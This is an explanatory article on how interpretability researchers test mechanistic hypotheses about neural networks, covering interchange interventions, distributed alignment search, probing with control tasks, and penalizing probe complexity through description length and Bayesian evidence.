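# Penalizing explainer complexity when judging mechanistic hypotheses about AI systems

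## Maps between a hypothesis and a network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain the internal steps by which a neural network computes its output. An explanation starts as a mechanistic hypothesis, a claim that the network uses certain named intermediate steps. The network contains only long lists of numbers, with no labels for those steps, so testing the hypothesis also requires a map, a function that links the numbers to the terms of the hypothesis. Investigators usually fit this map to data, and a flexible enough map can make a false hypothesis look true. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to penalize complexity in the map, or more broadly in the explainer, which is the map together with whatever else the investigator supplies to turn the numbers into an explanation.

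Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that a simple algorithm that faithfully explains a network can support guarantees about the network's behavior, and that the lack of such an algorithm could raise doubts about whether the network is safe and trustworthy. Both conclusions depend on a sound map between the algorithm and the network.

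### Hidden states and a hypothesis about them

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using fixed weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is called the network's hidden state, or activations, at that layer. This list may have 16 numbers in a small experimental network, while BERT, an early language model, has 768 for each piece of text.

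The running example is hierarchical equality, a task psychologists devised to test whether animals and infants can recognise a relation between relations. Interpretability researchers later adopted it. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, and the correct answer is True when (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), that is, when both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False.

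One natural hypothesis is that a network trained on this task compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. Researchers write such a hypothesis as a causal graph, in which each node holds a value computed from the nodes that feed into it:

```
 x1     x2        x3     x4
   \   /            \   /
 B1: x1 = x2?     B2: x3 = x4?
        \            /
         C: B1 = B2?
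```

A network might instead compute only B1 as a separate step and do everything else at once, or it might carry x1 forward and do all the computation at the end. Each of these graphs gives the right answer on every input, so we need evidence from the hidden states to tell them apart.

### Reading a label off the hidden state

The investigator can look for that evidence by trying to predict B1 from the hidden state. She runs the network on many inputs, records the hidden state each time, and labels each record by whether the first pair matched. She then trains a second model, called a probe, to predict the label from the record. The network does not change during this process.

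Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed this method and its problems. If a probe is right 87.8% of the time, it is hard to say whether that is high or low, because probes can also extract a good deal from networks with random weights, and an expressive probe (one from a family that covers a wide range of functions) can memorise its training labels. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which have less room to memorise. Others argue for using the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden state contains. The two groups are partly answering different questions, since information can be present in a hidden state without being easy to extract.

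Finding a label also does not show that the network uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the hidden states.

### Swapping part of the hidden state

An interchange intervention directly tests whether the network uses part of its hidden state in the way the hypothesis claims. The investigator runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then runs the base again with part of its hidden state replaced by the same part of the source's hidden state. The matching operation on the causal graph sets B1 to its value for the source and leaves the other inputs to C unchanged. If the replaced part carries B1, the network and the graph should give the same answer.

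*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-made network small enough to work through on paper. Its inputs, x1 to x4, are each 0 or 1. In the first layer, H1 is x1 − x2 and H2 is x2 − x1, with negative results replaced by zero, and H3 and H4 are calculated the same way from x3 and x4. The sum L = H1 + H2 is therefore 0 if x1 and x2 match and 1 if they differ, and R = H3 + H4 does the same for x3 and x4. The remaining layers compute |L − R| − 0.99 × (L + R), again replacing a negative result with zero. The answer is True if the final number is zero.

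| | Base (0, 0, 1, 0) | Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | Base, with H1 and H2 from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| H3, H4 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Final number | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0 − 1.98, so 0 |
| Network's answer | False | False | True |
| B1, B2 in the graph | match, no match | no match, match | no match, no match |
| Graph's answer | False | False | True |

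The True in the last column appears because the altered state combines two mismatches, as the graph predicts. It is not a copy of either ordinary run's result, since both end in False.

A different source distinguishes the hypothesis from one of its rivals, that H1 and H2 carry x1. With (1, 1, 0, 0) as the source, H1 and H2 are zero in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still answers False. The graph with B1 and B2 predicts this, because the first two values are equal in both inputs. Under the rival hypothesis, the swap would have the same effect as changing the base to (1, 0, 1, 0), and the answer would be True.

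A single swap is weak evidence, so investigators run many and report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. An IIA of 1 means every swap came out as predicted, and guessing gives about 0.5 on a task with balanced True and False answers. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to the network's ordinary accuracy. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) built a larger hand-made network for hierarchical equality, in which each object is one of three shapes. That allows 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, and the network matched the graph on all of them.

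### Training the map

In these hand-made networks, particular neurons belong to particular pairs because their designers chose the weights that way. Training rarely produces this layout. One neuron usually contributes to several concepts, and one concept is spread over many neurons, so swapping whole neurons can give the wrong result.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues show that a correct hypothesis can fail a test simply because the test uses the wrong coordinates. Their example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes "and", so it should output True only if both inputs are 1. The network rotates its pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, and outputs True if the sum exceeds 1.8. For the base input (0, 1) the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94), and for the source input (1, 1) it is (0.60, 1.28). The hypothesis is that the network keeps the two inputs apart and then combines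 them, so giving the base the source's first input should produce True. Replacing the base's first neuron value with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs False. If the investigator first rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's now gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28), and the sum of 1.88 produces True.

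Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by training:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates to set aside for each variable in the hypothesis.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record both hidden states.
3. Apply an invertible map to both states, which re-describes them in new coordinates.
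4. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's.
5. Apply the inverse of the map, put the result back into the network, and run the remaining layers.
6. Compare the output with the one the causal graph gives for the same swap, and adjust the map slightly to bring them closer.

The investigator repeats steps 2 to 6 over a large set of swaps. The network's weights stay frozen, and only the map changes. The map in step 3, called an alignment map, has to be invertible so that the altered state can go back into the network with nothing lost. Coordinates that belong to no variable keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a separate subspace for activity that does not matter to the hypothesis.

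On a trained three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer, Geiger and colleagues used learned rotations to reach an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer for the graph with both B1 and B2. No alignment they tried with unrotated neurons did better than 0.73. At the third layer, the learned rotations reached only 0.50, and the graph that only carries x1 forward stayed close to 0.5 at every layer. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network computes the two equalities. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, with 1,280,000 swaps for fitting and a separate 10,000 for scoring.

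Even when the score is perfect, it can also be unclear what the swapped coordinates contain. In their other experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues fitted a rotation to a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another. They found coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. A further rotation then split those coordinates into what looked like separate records of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the coordinates stored the words rather than the relation between them. When they tried the same split on the equality network, the IIA was only about 0.5, which strengthens the case that this network represents the relation itself.

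### Families of maps

DAS does not specify which kind of invertible map to use. The options differ in expressiveness, and each rests on an assumption about how networks store information.

The identity map leaves the hidden state unchanged, so the investigator only chooses which neurons to swap. Investigators who use it assume that neurons are the natural units of storage. A rotation describes the state along new perpendicular axes, so it can isolate a quantity spread over many neurons if that quantity lies along a straight direction. A general invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the axes. For a hidden state of 16 numbers, a rotation has 120 free parameters and a general linear map has 256. Non-linear maps can also bend the space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues build theirs from reversible residual networks, which are neural networks with an exact inverse, and make them more expressive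 by adding or widening layers.

Rotations and other linear maps rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store features along directions, or in linear subspaces, of the hidden state. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, which covers all features that a network uses, from a weak form, which covers some. The weak form is well supported. Researchers have found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing the hidden state along them changes the model's behaviour accordingly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for today's main type of language model.

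Linear maps can handle some of the counterexamples. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can swap two coordinates together. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols are a harder case, because they store a symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector, so that different positions form layers like those of an onion. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) see growing evidence of non-linear storage in neural networks generally. Evidence about one feature does not settle how a network stores another, so an investigator with a new hypothesis seldom knows which family of maps is the right one.

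### Credit for the network, credit for the map

The choice matters because IIA, like the accuracy of a probe, depends on both the network and the map. If the family of maps is too narrow, a true hypothesis can fail, as it does for the "and" network. A false hypothesis may pass if the family is too wide, because DAS adjusts the map to raise the same score that later counts as evidence. A high IIA may therefore mean that the network computes B1 and B2, or that the map turns the source's numbers into the predicted output in some other way.

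Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested for this by running DAS on networks with random weights, which solve the task no better than chance. In small networks, a rotation could not raise IIA. It could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search then had far more random structure to use. They took this as reassurance that DAS cannot create new behaviour from nothing, though the result is less reassuring as the search space grows. Non-linear maps have no such protection in principle. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some invertible map matches the two. Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that even with rotations or linear maps, a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, meaning a close match between the explanation and what the network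 does, both internally and at its output.

Unlike those who would exclude complicated maps from the definition of a match, Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even when only a complicated map connects the two, because the map still gives real control over the network's output. But they deny that every such match explains much. They think a good explanation should help predict what the system does on untried inputs, and they expect the restrictions on maps that achieve this to vary with the system and the task.

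Researchers working with probes had already faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues note, never settled it. There are four main ways to account for the map's complexity. Description length is the number of bits needed to state the map plus the number needed to correct its errors, so extra complexity improves the score only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds to the map. Bayesian evidence is the probability that a family of maps gives to the data, averaged over the family's parameters under a prior. It is higher for families that fit the data well but could not have fit almost anything. An accuracy-complexity curve shows the best accuracy reachable at each level of complexity, instead of a single score at a level the investigator chose. A held-out test scores the map on data not used to fit it, where memorised answers are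 of little use.

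## Part-of-speech probes charged by description length

Researchers began to penalize probes for their complexity after finding that a probe can learn meaningless labels almost as well as real ones. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its hidden state in ELMo, an early language model. Their data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons was right 97.3% of the time. When Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe on those tags, it was right 92.8% of the time.

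### Arbitrary tags as a control

They called the exercise with random tags a control task. The investigator assigns each distinct word a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. If "dog" gets the adjective tag, it is tagged as an adjective everywhere. No rule connects one word's tag with another's, so a probe can label new sentences correctly only by identifying each word from its hidden state and applying the tag it memorised for that word in training.

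A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity is 26.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the probe with 1,000 neurons. The larger probe is only slightly more accurate on real tags, and that lead may reflect what the probe can learn rather than what ELMo stores. The larger probe also tended to label singular names ending in "s" as plurals, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself.

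Hewitt and Liang recommended probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control task. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 left accuracy on real tags at 97.2% and cut accuracy on random tags to 80.6%, which raised selectivity to 16.6. But they picked these settings by hand, and the definition of selectivity does not specify how much real accuracy to give up for it. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, their tuned probe with two hidden layers had an accuracy of 92.8% and a selectivity of 3.0. Their tuned bilinear probe, a relative of the linear probe that compares pairs of words, had an accuracy of 91.0% and a selectivity of 7.9. The same problem arises when comparing layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has the higher accuracy on parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%), but its second layer has the higher selectivity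 (31.4 against 26.0). They left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

Belinkov notes that random tags suit control tasks for properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build a control for a property of a whole sentence. Selectivity also assumes that accuracy on the control task comes entirely from the probe, but hidden states carry the identity of the word, which is most of what the task requires. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that queries the language model through a prompt scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion.

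### The cost of stating a probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes the probe's complexity, so nobody has to tune the probe first. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states x1 to xn, but only Alice has the labels y1 to yn, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

If Alice and the receiver already had the same probe, she could use short codes for labels to which the probe gives high probability. A label with probability p takes −log2 p bits, which is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. Without a probe, Alice can use the baseline, a uniform code, which treats all K labels as equally likely and uses log2 K bits for each, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.

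Bob does not have Alice's probe, so she has to send that too. In a two-part code she sends the probe's weights, θ, and then the labels:

```
L(two-part) = L(θ) + Σ −log2 p_θ(y_i | x_i)
```

To send the weights, Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, which gives how likely each possible weight is, and a precision ε. Sending m weights θ then takes −log2(α(θ) × ε^m) bits. If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of 1 sent to a precision of 0.1 takes 5.4 bits. Voita and Titov's main probe has about two million weights, so at roughly five bits each, sending them would take ten million bits, about twice what the uniform code needs for all the tags in the training data. Voita and Titov call such codes highly inefficient for neural networks.

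The variational code is cheaper because it does not give every weight an exact value. Alice describes each weight by a distribution, and together these form β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for the rest. The cost is:

```
L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) + average over θ from β of [ Σ −log2 p_θ(y_i | x_i) ]
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β has moved from the prior. With the same bell-curve prior, a weight of 1 give or take 0.1 costs 3.3 bits, and a weight of 1 give or take 0.5 costs 1.2 bits. A weight whose distribution never leaves the prior costs nothing, so a large probe can be cheap if most of its weights do not matter. Training adjusts β to make the whole sum as small as possible. (The sum can never be smaller than −log2 of the Bayesian evidence, which connects this charge to the next one.)

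### Counting early errors

The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending weights altogether. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and its learning algorithm, and then proceed in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. Because they start from the same point and follow the same procedure, they end up with identical probes.
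3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, training on more labels each time, until Bob has every label.

If t1 is the size of the first block and θ_i are the weights after training on the first i blocks, then:

```
L(online) = t1 × log2 K + Σ over later blocks of [ Σ −log2 p_θ_i(y_j | x_j) ]
```

where block i + 1 uses the weights θ_i. Nothing in this formula refers to the size of the probe. A complex probe costs more only if it needs many examples before it predicts well, because its early errors stay in the total. Voita and Titov's first block ends at 0.1% of the data, and each later one ends at about twice the share of the one before, up to 100%.

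An invented example with 800 labels and two possible tags shows how the total description length builds up. One probe learns the real tags quickly, while the other has to memorise random tags.

| Labels sent | Labels used to train the probe | Cost of real tags | Cost of random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
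| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.25 = 50 bits | 200 × 0.6 = 120 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 bits | 400 × 0.3 = 120 bits |
| Total | | 240 bits | 430 bits |

Suppose that after training on all 800 labels both probes reach 0.1 bits per label. Their accuracies would look similar, but their codelengths are 240 and 430 bits. If Alice and Bob already had the trained probe, Alice could send either set of labels in 80 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the excess, here 160 and 350 bits, as the probe's share of the codelength. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also derives the final model's description length from the online codelength, on the grounds that Bob can fit that model himself without receiving any more bits.

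### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. The training data contained about 950,000 tagged words. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without regard to its sentence, and layers 1 and 2 add context. In the table, codelengths are in thousands of bits (kbits). The uniform code would need more than 5,000 kbits.

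| | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational codelength, real / random | Online codelength, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, probe accuracy differs by less than six points between the part-of-speech tags and the random tags, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. Under the variational code, they take about 0.5 bits per word, compared with 0.09 for the part-of-speech tags.

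At layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, yet the real tags have the shorter codelength. Accuracy is higher for random tags because they depend only on the word, which layer 0 identifies whatever the context. Real parts of speech often depend on the rest of the sentence, which layer 0 leaves out. Random tags take a longer code because the probe has to memorise a larger table for them. The variational method that Voita and Titov used removes unneeded neurons during training. The trained probe kept 33 and 49 neurons in its two hidden layers for real tags at layer 0, and 214 and 137 for random tags, or about seven times as many weights.

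Voita and Titov describe codelength as correct at layer 0 and accuracy as wrong. That holds if the aim is to find simple regularities that relate hidden states to labels. But accuracy is enough for an investigator who only wants to know how well layer 0 predicts each set of tags.

### Ten probes and five seeds

To see whether these results depended on the probe, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe settings, combining one or two hidden layers with widths of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 and 50 neurons. At layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags had the shorter codelength in all ten. The real tags' codelengths also varied little across settings, ranging at layer 1 from 82 to 85 kbits under the variational code and from 87 to 96 kbits under the online code.

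The order of the layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2, while with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%. The layers' codelengths, however, stayed well apart across five seeds.

The codelengths of random tags varied much more across probes. At layer 0 they ranged from 275 to 438 kbits under the online code, and the narrowest probes had the longest. Random tags therefore took between 1.7 and 2.7 times as many bits as real ones, depending on the probe. In this experiment, the choice of probe affected the size of the gap but not which task had the longer codelength. The ten probes were also similar, since none was linear and all used the same optimiser and initial learning rate.

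For part-of-speech labels, the variational and online codes rank the layers in the same order. Voita and Titov found this surprising, because *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) had reported that variational codes compress labels poorly with deep networks while online codes compress them well. They speculated that the earlier result came from the variational method that paper used.

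The two codes also disagree on some results in their second experiment, which compares ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 are random, on seven language tasks. Both codes usually separate the two networks more clearly than accuracy does. On parts of speech at layer 1, accuracy is 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random copy, while the online codelengths are 192 and 294 kbits. But on coreference, which asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational codelength at layer 2 is shorter for the random copy (54.3 kbits, against 56.8 for the trained network), while the online codelength is shorter for the trained network (55 kbits, against 65). The codes also disagree, by small margins, about whether layer 1 or layer 2 is better for recognising named entities and for classifying relations between words.

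### What the codes leave to the investigator

A codelength is a number of bits under a particular code, which someone has to choose. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a family of models does not determine a code by itself. In the variational code, much of the choice lies in the prior. Encoding a weight of 1, give or take 0.1, takes 3.3 bits if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, but 72 bits if the prior's standard deviation is 0.1. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) builds this dependence into its definitions by taking the description length of a function to be the length of the shortest hypothesis that produces it under a given code.

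The online code needs no explicit prior over weights, but its length depends on how the probe learns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give the example of a high learning rate that makes early predictions worse but leads to a better final model. The online codelength can then rise even though the finished probe is better. The codelength also varies with the order of the labels, so they advise using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders.

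A codelength can also fail to separate networks that differ in quality. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied the online code to versions of CoVe, a set of word representations taken from a translation network. Better versions tended to have shorter codelengths, but a wide range of versions had indistinguishable codelengths. According to the paper, the method also needs categorical labels, so it does not apply directly to probes that predict a quantity, such as the distance between two words in a parse tree.

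### Rankings that change with the number of labels

The amount of labelled data also affects which layer has the shortest codelength. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) computed online codelengths for part-of-speech tags in ELMo and found that layer 0 had the shortest with 461 labels, while layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838.

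This happens because codelength adds up errors from the first label to the last. A layer from which a probe quickly learns a rough rule does well on a small dataset, but a layer from which it needs more examples to learn a better rule catches up as the dataset grows. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. One representation contains a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other contains raw data from which a probe can learn the exact rule, given enough examples. The noisy copy has the shorter codelength on small datasets, but the raw data does on large ones.

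They propose to fix the quality of the predictor instead of the size of the dataset. The investigator chooses a tolerance, ε, which is the loss per label that counts as solving the task. (This ε has nothing to do with the precision of the weights.) Surplus description length adds up only the loss above that tolerance:

```
SDL = Σ from i = 1 to ∞ of max(0, L(i) − ε)
```

Here L(i) is the expected loss on a new label after training on i labels. In the 800-label example, a tolerance of 0.2 bits gives the real tags a surplus of 80 + 30 + 10 + 0 = 120 bits and the random tags a surplus of 80 + 70 + 80 + 40 = 270 bits. Once the loss stays below 0.2 bits, further labels add nothing to either total, but an ordinary codelength grows without limit whenever the hidden state does not fully determine the label.

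For ELMo, Whitney and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.1. Their figures are in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength, 461 labels | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Codelength, 474,838 labels | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus, 461 labels | more than 479 | more than 529 | more than 562 |
| Surplus, 474,838 labels | more than 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |

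With 461 labels, no probe reaches the tolerance, so the method returns only lower bounds and no ranking. The larger dataset gives definite values for layers 1 and 2, but the layer 0 probe still does not reach the tolerance. This is an improvement because the small dataset no longer produces a confident wrong answer.

The investigator still has to choose the tolerance, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose the noisy copy in the extreme case is wrong for one label in ten, so the best possible loss is 0.47 bits per label. A probe trained on the noisy copy reaches a tolerance of 0.5 bits with almost no training, but it can never reach 0.1 bits, so the surplus at that tolerance is infinite. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data. They acknowledge that the result still depends on the probe and its learning algorithm,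 and suggest that future work combine several algorithms.

Donoway and colleagues remove the tolerance by using the finished model's loss on new data. Their excess description length is the online codelength minus n times that loss. If the finished probes in the 800-label example also have a loss of 0.1 bits per label on new data, their excess description lengths are 160 and 350 bits. Donoway and colleagues intend the measure to help determine whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. When every example has its own random label, the expected excess is zero, because nothing learned from one example helps with another. In Hewitt and Liang's control, however, a word keeps its random tag in new sentences, so a probe that memorises the table of tags improves on new data, and the excess includes the bits for that table. To penalise memorisation,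 an investigator would still need to compare the real task with a control.

### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use the online code, which works with an ordinary probe and training. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to test whether models of word forms encode features of speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to look for gender information. Both compare the codelength with that of the uniform code. The resulting compression score makes datasets of different sizes easier to compare but does not remove the dependence on size that Whitney and colleagues found. In the 800-label example, the compression of the real tags rises from 2.0 after 400 labels to 3.3 after 800.

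Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) also took the method beyond language in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*. They used online codes to test whether Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, represents the frequency of a sine wave. They searched over 100 settings of the probe and its training for the shortest codelength. Alice would have to tell Bob which setting she had chosen, but picking one from an agreed list of 100 takes less than seven bits, so the search adds little to the codelength. It still departs from Voita and Titov's promise that investigators would not need to search for settings.

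Control tasks remain common too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. But the way researchers randomise the labels has changed, which affects what the control can detect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes stay at chance, with average accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task with two equally common answers. This is good evidence against a leak in the test data but weak evidence about memorisation, because even a probe that memorised every shuffled label could not predict new ones.

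*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) stays closer to the original idea. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gives every state at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than this second control.

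Probing alone cannot show that a network uses a property, but some evidence suggests that codelength is related to use. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which shorter codelengths for a property were associated with predictions consistent with it. Pagani and colleagues tested for use more directly. After probing Chronos-Bolt, they removed the linearly readable information about frequency from its layers and measured how far the frequencies of its forecasts drifted.

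## Twenty-eight labelling tasks scored by Bayesian evidence

Voita and Titov's variational code is a bound on the Bayesian evidence, the average probability that a family of probes gives to the labels. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer and Torroba Hennigen (2022) used the evidence itself to compare representations on 28 labelling tasks. A representation is any way of turning text into lists of numbers, such as BERT's hidden states. Immer and Torroba Hennigen argue that probing should measure a representation's inductive bias for a task, which is how strongly the representation tilts a learner towards the right labels before the learner has seen many of them.

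They score a representation R and a family of probes P together:

```
p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, P, θ) × p(θ | P) dθ
```

Here θ is the probe's weights, p(θ | P) is the prior over them, and the other factor is the joint probability of all the labels under a probe with those weights. Ordinary training finds a single θ that makes this factor large. The integral instead averages the factor over the prior, including the many weight settings that fit badly.

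### The Occam effect

An invented example shows why the average penalizes a flexible probe. Suppose a hidden state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the investigator has a yes or no label for each number. One family of probes answers yes above a cutoff, which has five possible positions, from "always no" to "always yes". The other family is a lookup table that stores a separate answer for each number, so it has 16 possible settings. Within each family, all settings are equally likely in advance, and every probe gives its own answer a probability of 0.9.

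| | Labels no, no, yes, yes | Labels no, yes, no, yes |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, best setting | 0.656 | 0.073 |
| Lookup table, best setting | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Cutoff, evidence | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Lookup table, evidence | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Both families fit the first set of labels equally well, but the cutoff has 2.6 times the evidence. Within a family, the probabilities of all 16 possible sets of labels must add up to 1. The lookup table can fit any of them, so each gets only 1/16. The cutoff family puts most of its probability on five orderly patterns, including the first set of labels. A family that can fit many other datasets has less probability left for the one observed, which is called the Occam effect.

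A complex probe can still score higher than a simple one if the data support it. On the second set of labels, the lookup table has nearly twice the evidence of the cutoff. If each number appears three times with those same labels, the lookup table has more than 100 times the evidence of the cutoff.

The penalty depends on the functions a family tends to produce, and only indirectly on its number of weights. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of data on a straight line. A family of straight lines through the origin and a family of polynomials with 100 terms can both fit the data, but a polynomial with randomly drawn coefficients is rarely close to straight. A family with many weights can still have high evidence if functions drawn from its prior usually agree with the data.

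### Approximating the average for a neural probe

For a neural probe with hidden layers, the integral has no practical exact solution. The Laplace approximation replaces it with the volume under a single bell-shaped hill. The investigator trains the probe to find the weights θ* at the top of the hill, where fit times prior is largest, and then measures how sharply the hill curves there:

```
log p(labels) ≈ log p(labels | θ*) + log p(θ*) − ½ log |H / 2π|
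```

H is a matrix of curvatures with one row and one column for each weight, and the bars denote its determinant. A sharp hill has a large determinant, which lowers the evidence, because only a small share of the weight settings that the prior allows would have fitted the data.

Suppose there is a single weight, and its prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the data fix the weight at 1, give or take 0.1, the prior and curvature terms together lower the log evidence by 4.0 bits. If the data fix the weight only to within 0.5, the two terms lower the log evidence by 1.7 bits.

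David MacKay proposed this approximation in 1992 for choosing between small neural networks. It is harder to use on large ones, because H for a probe with two million weights has four trillion entries. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) made it practical by estimating H from the network's first derivatives and then simplifying the result. The Kronecker-factored version keeps an approximate block of curvatures for each layer and ignores interactions between layers. The diagonal version needs less computation and treats every weight separately.

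The same estimate can set the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. In Bayesian terms, weight decay is a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and stronger decay means a narrower prior. If the prior is too narrow, the weights cannot grow enough to fit the labels. If it is too wide, the Occam penalty rises. The evidence is highest somewhere in between, so the investigator can search for that point:

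1. Choose a representation and a probe architecture, and train the probe's weights in the usual way for a while.
2. Estimate the evidence, and adjust each layer's weight decay in the direction that raises it.
3. Alternate between these steps until the values settle.
4. Repeat the procedure with other architectures, and keep the one with the highest evidence.

Scoring by Bayesian evidence doesn't need held-out labels. In a small test by Immer and colleagues, a network with weak weight decay classified almost 100% of its 265 training points correctly, and 86% of new points. The same architecture with weight decay tuned by evidence reached 89% on new points, and its estimated evidence was also higher.

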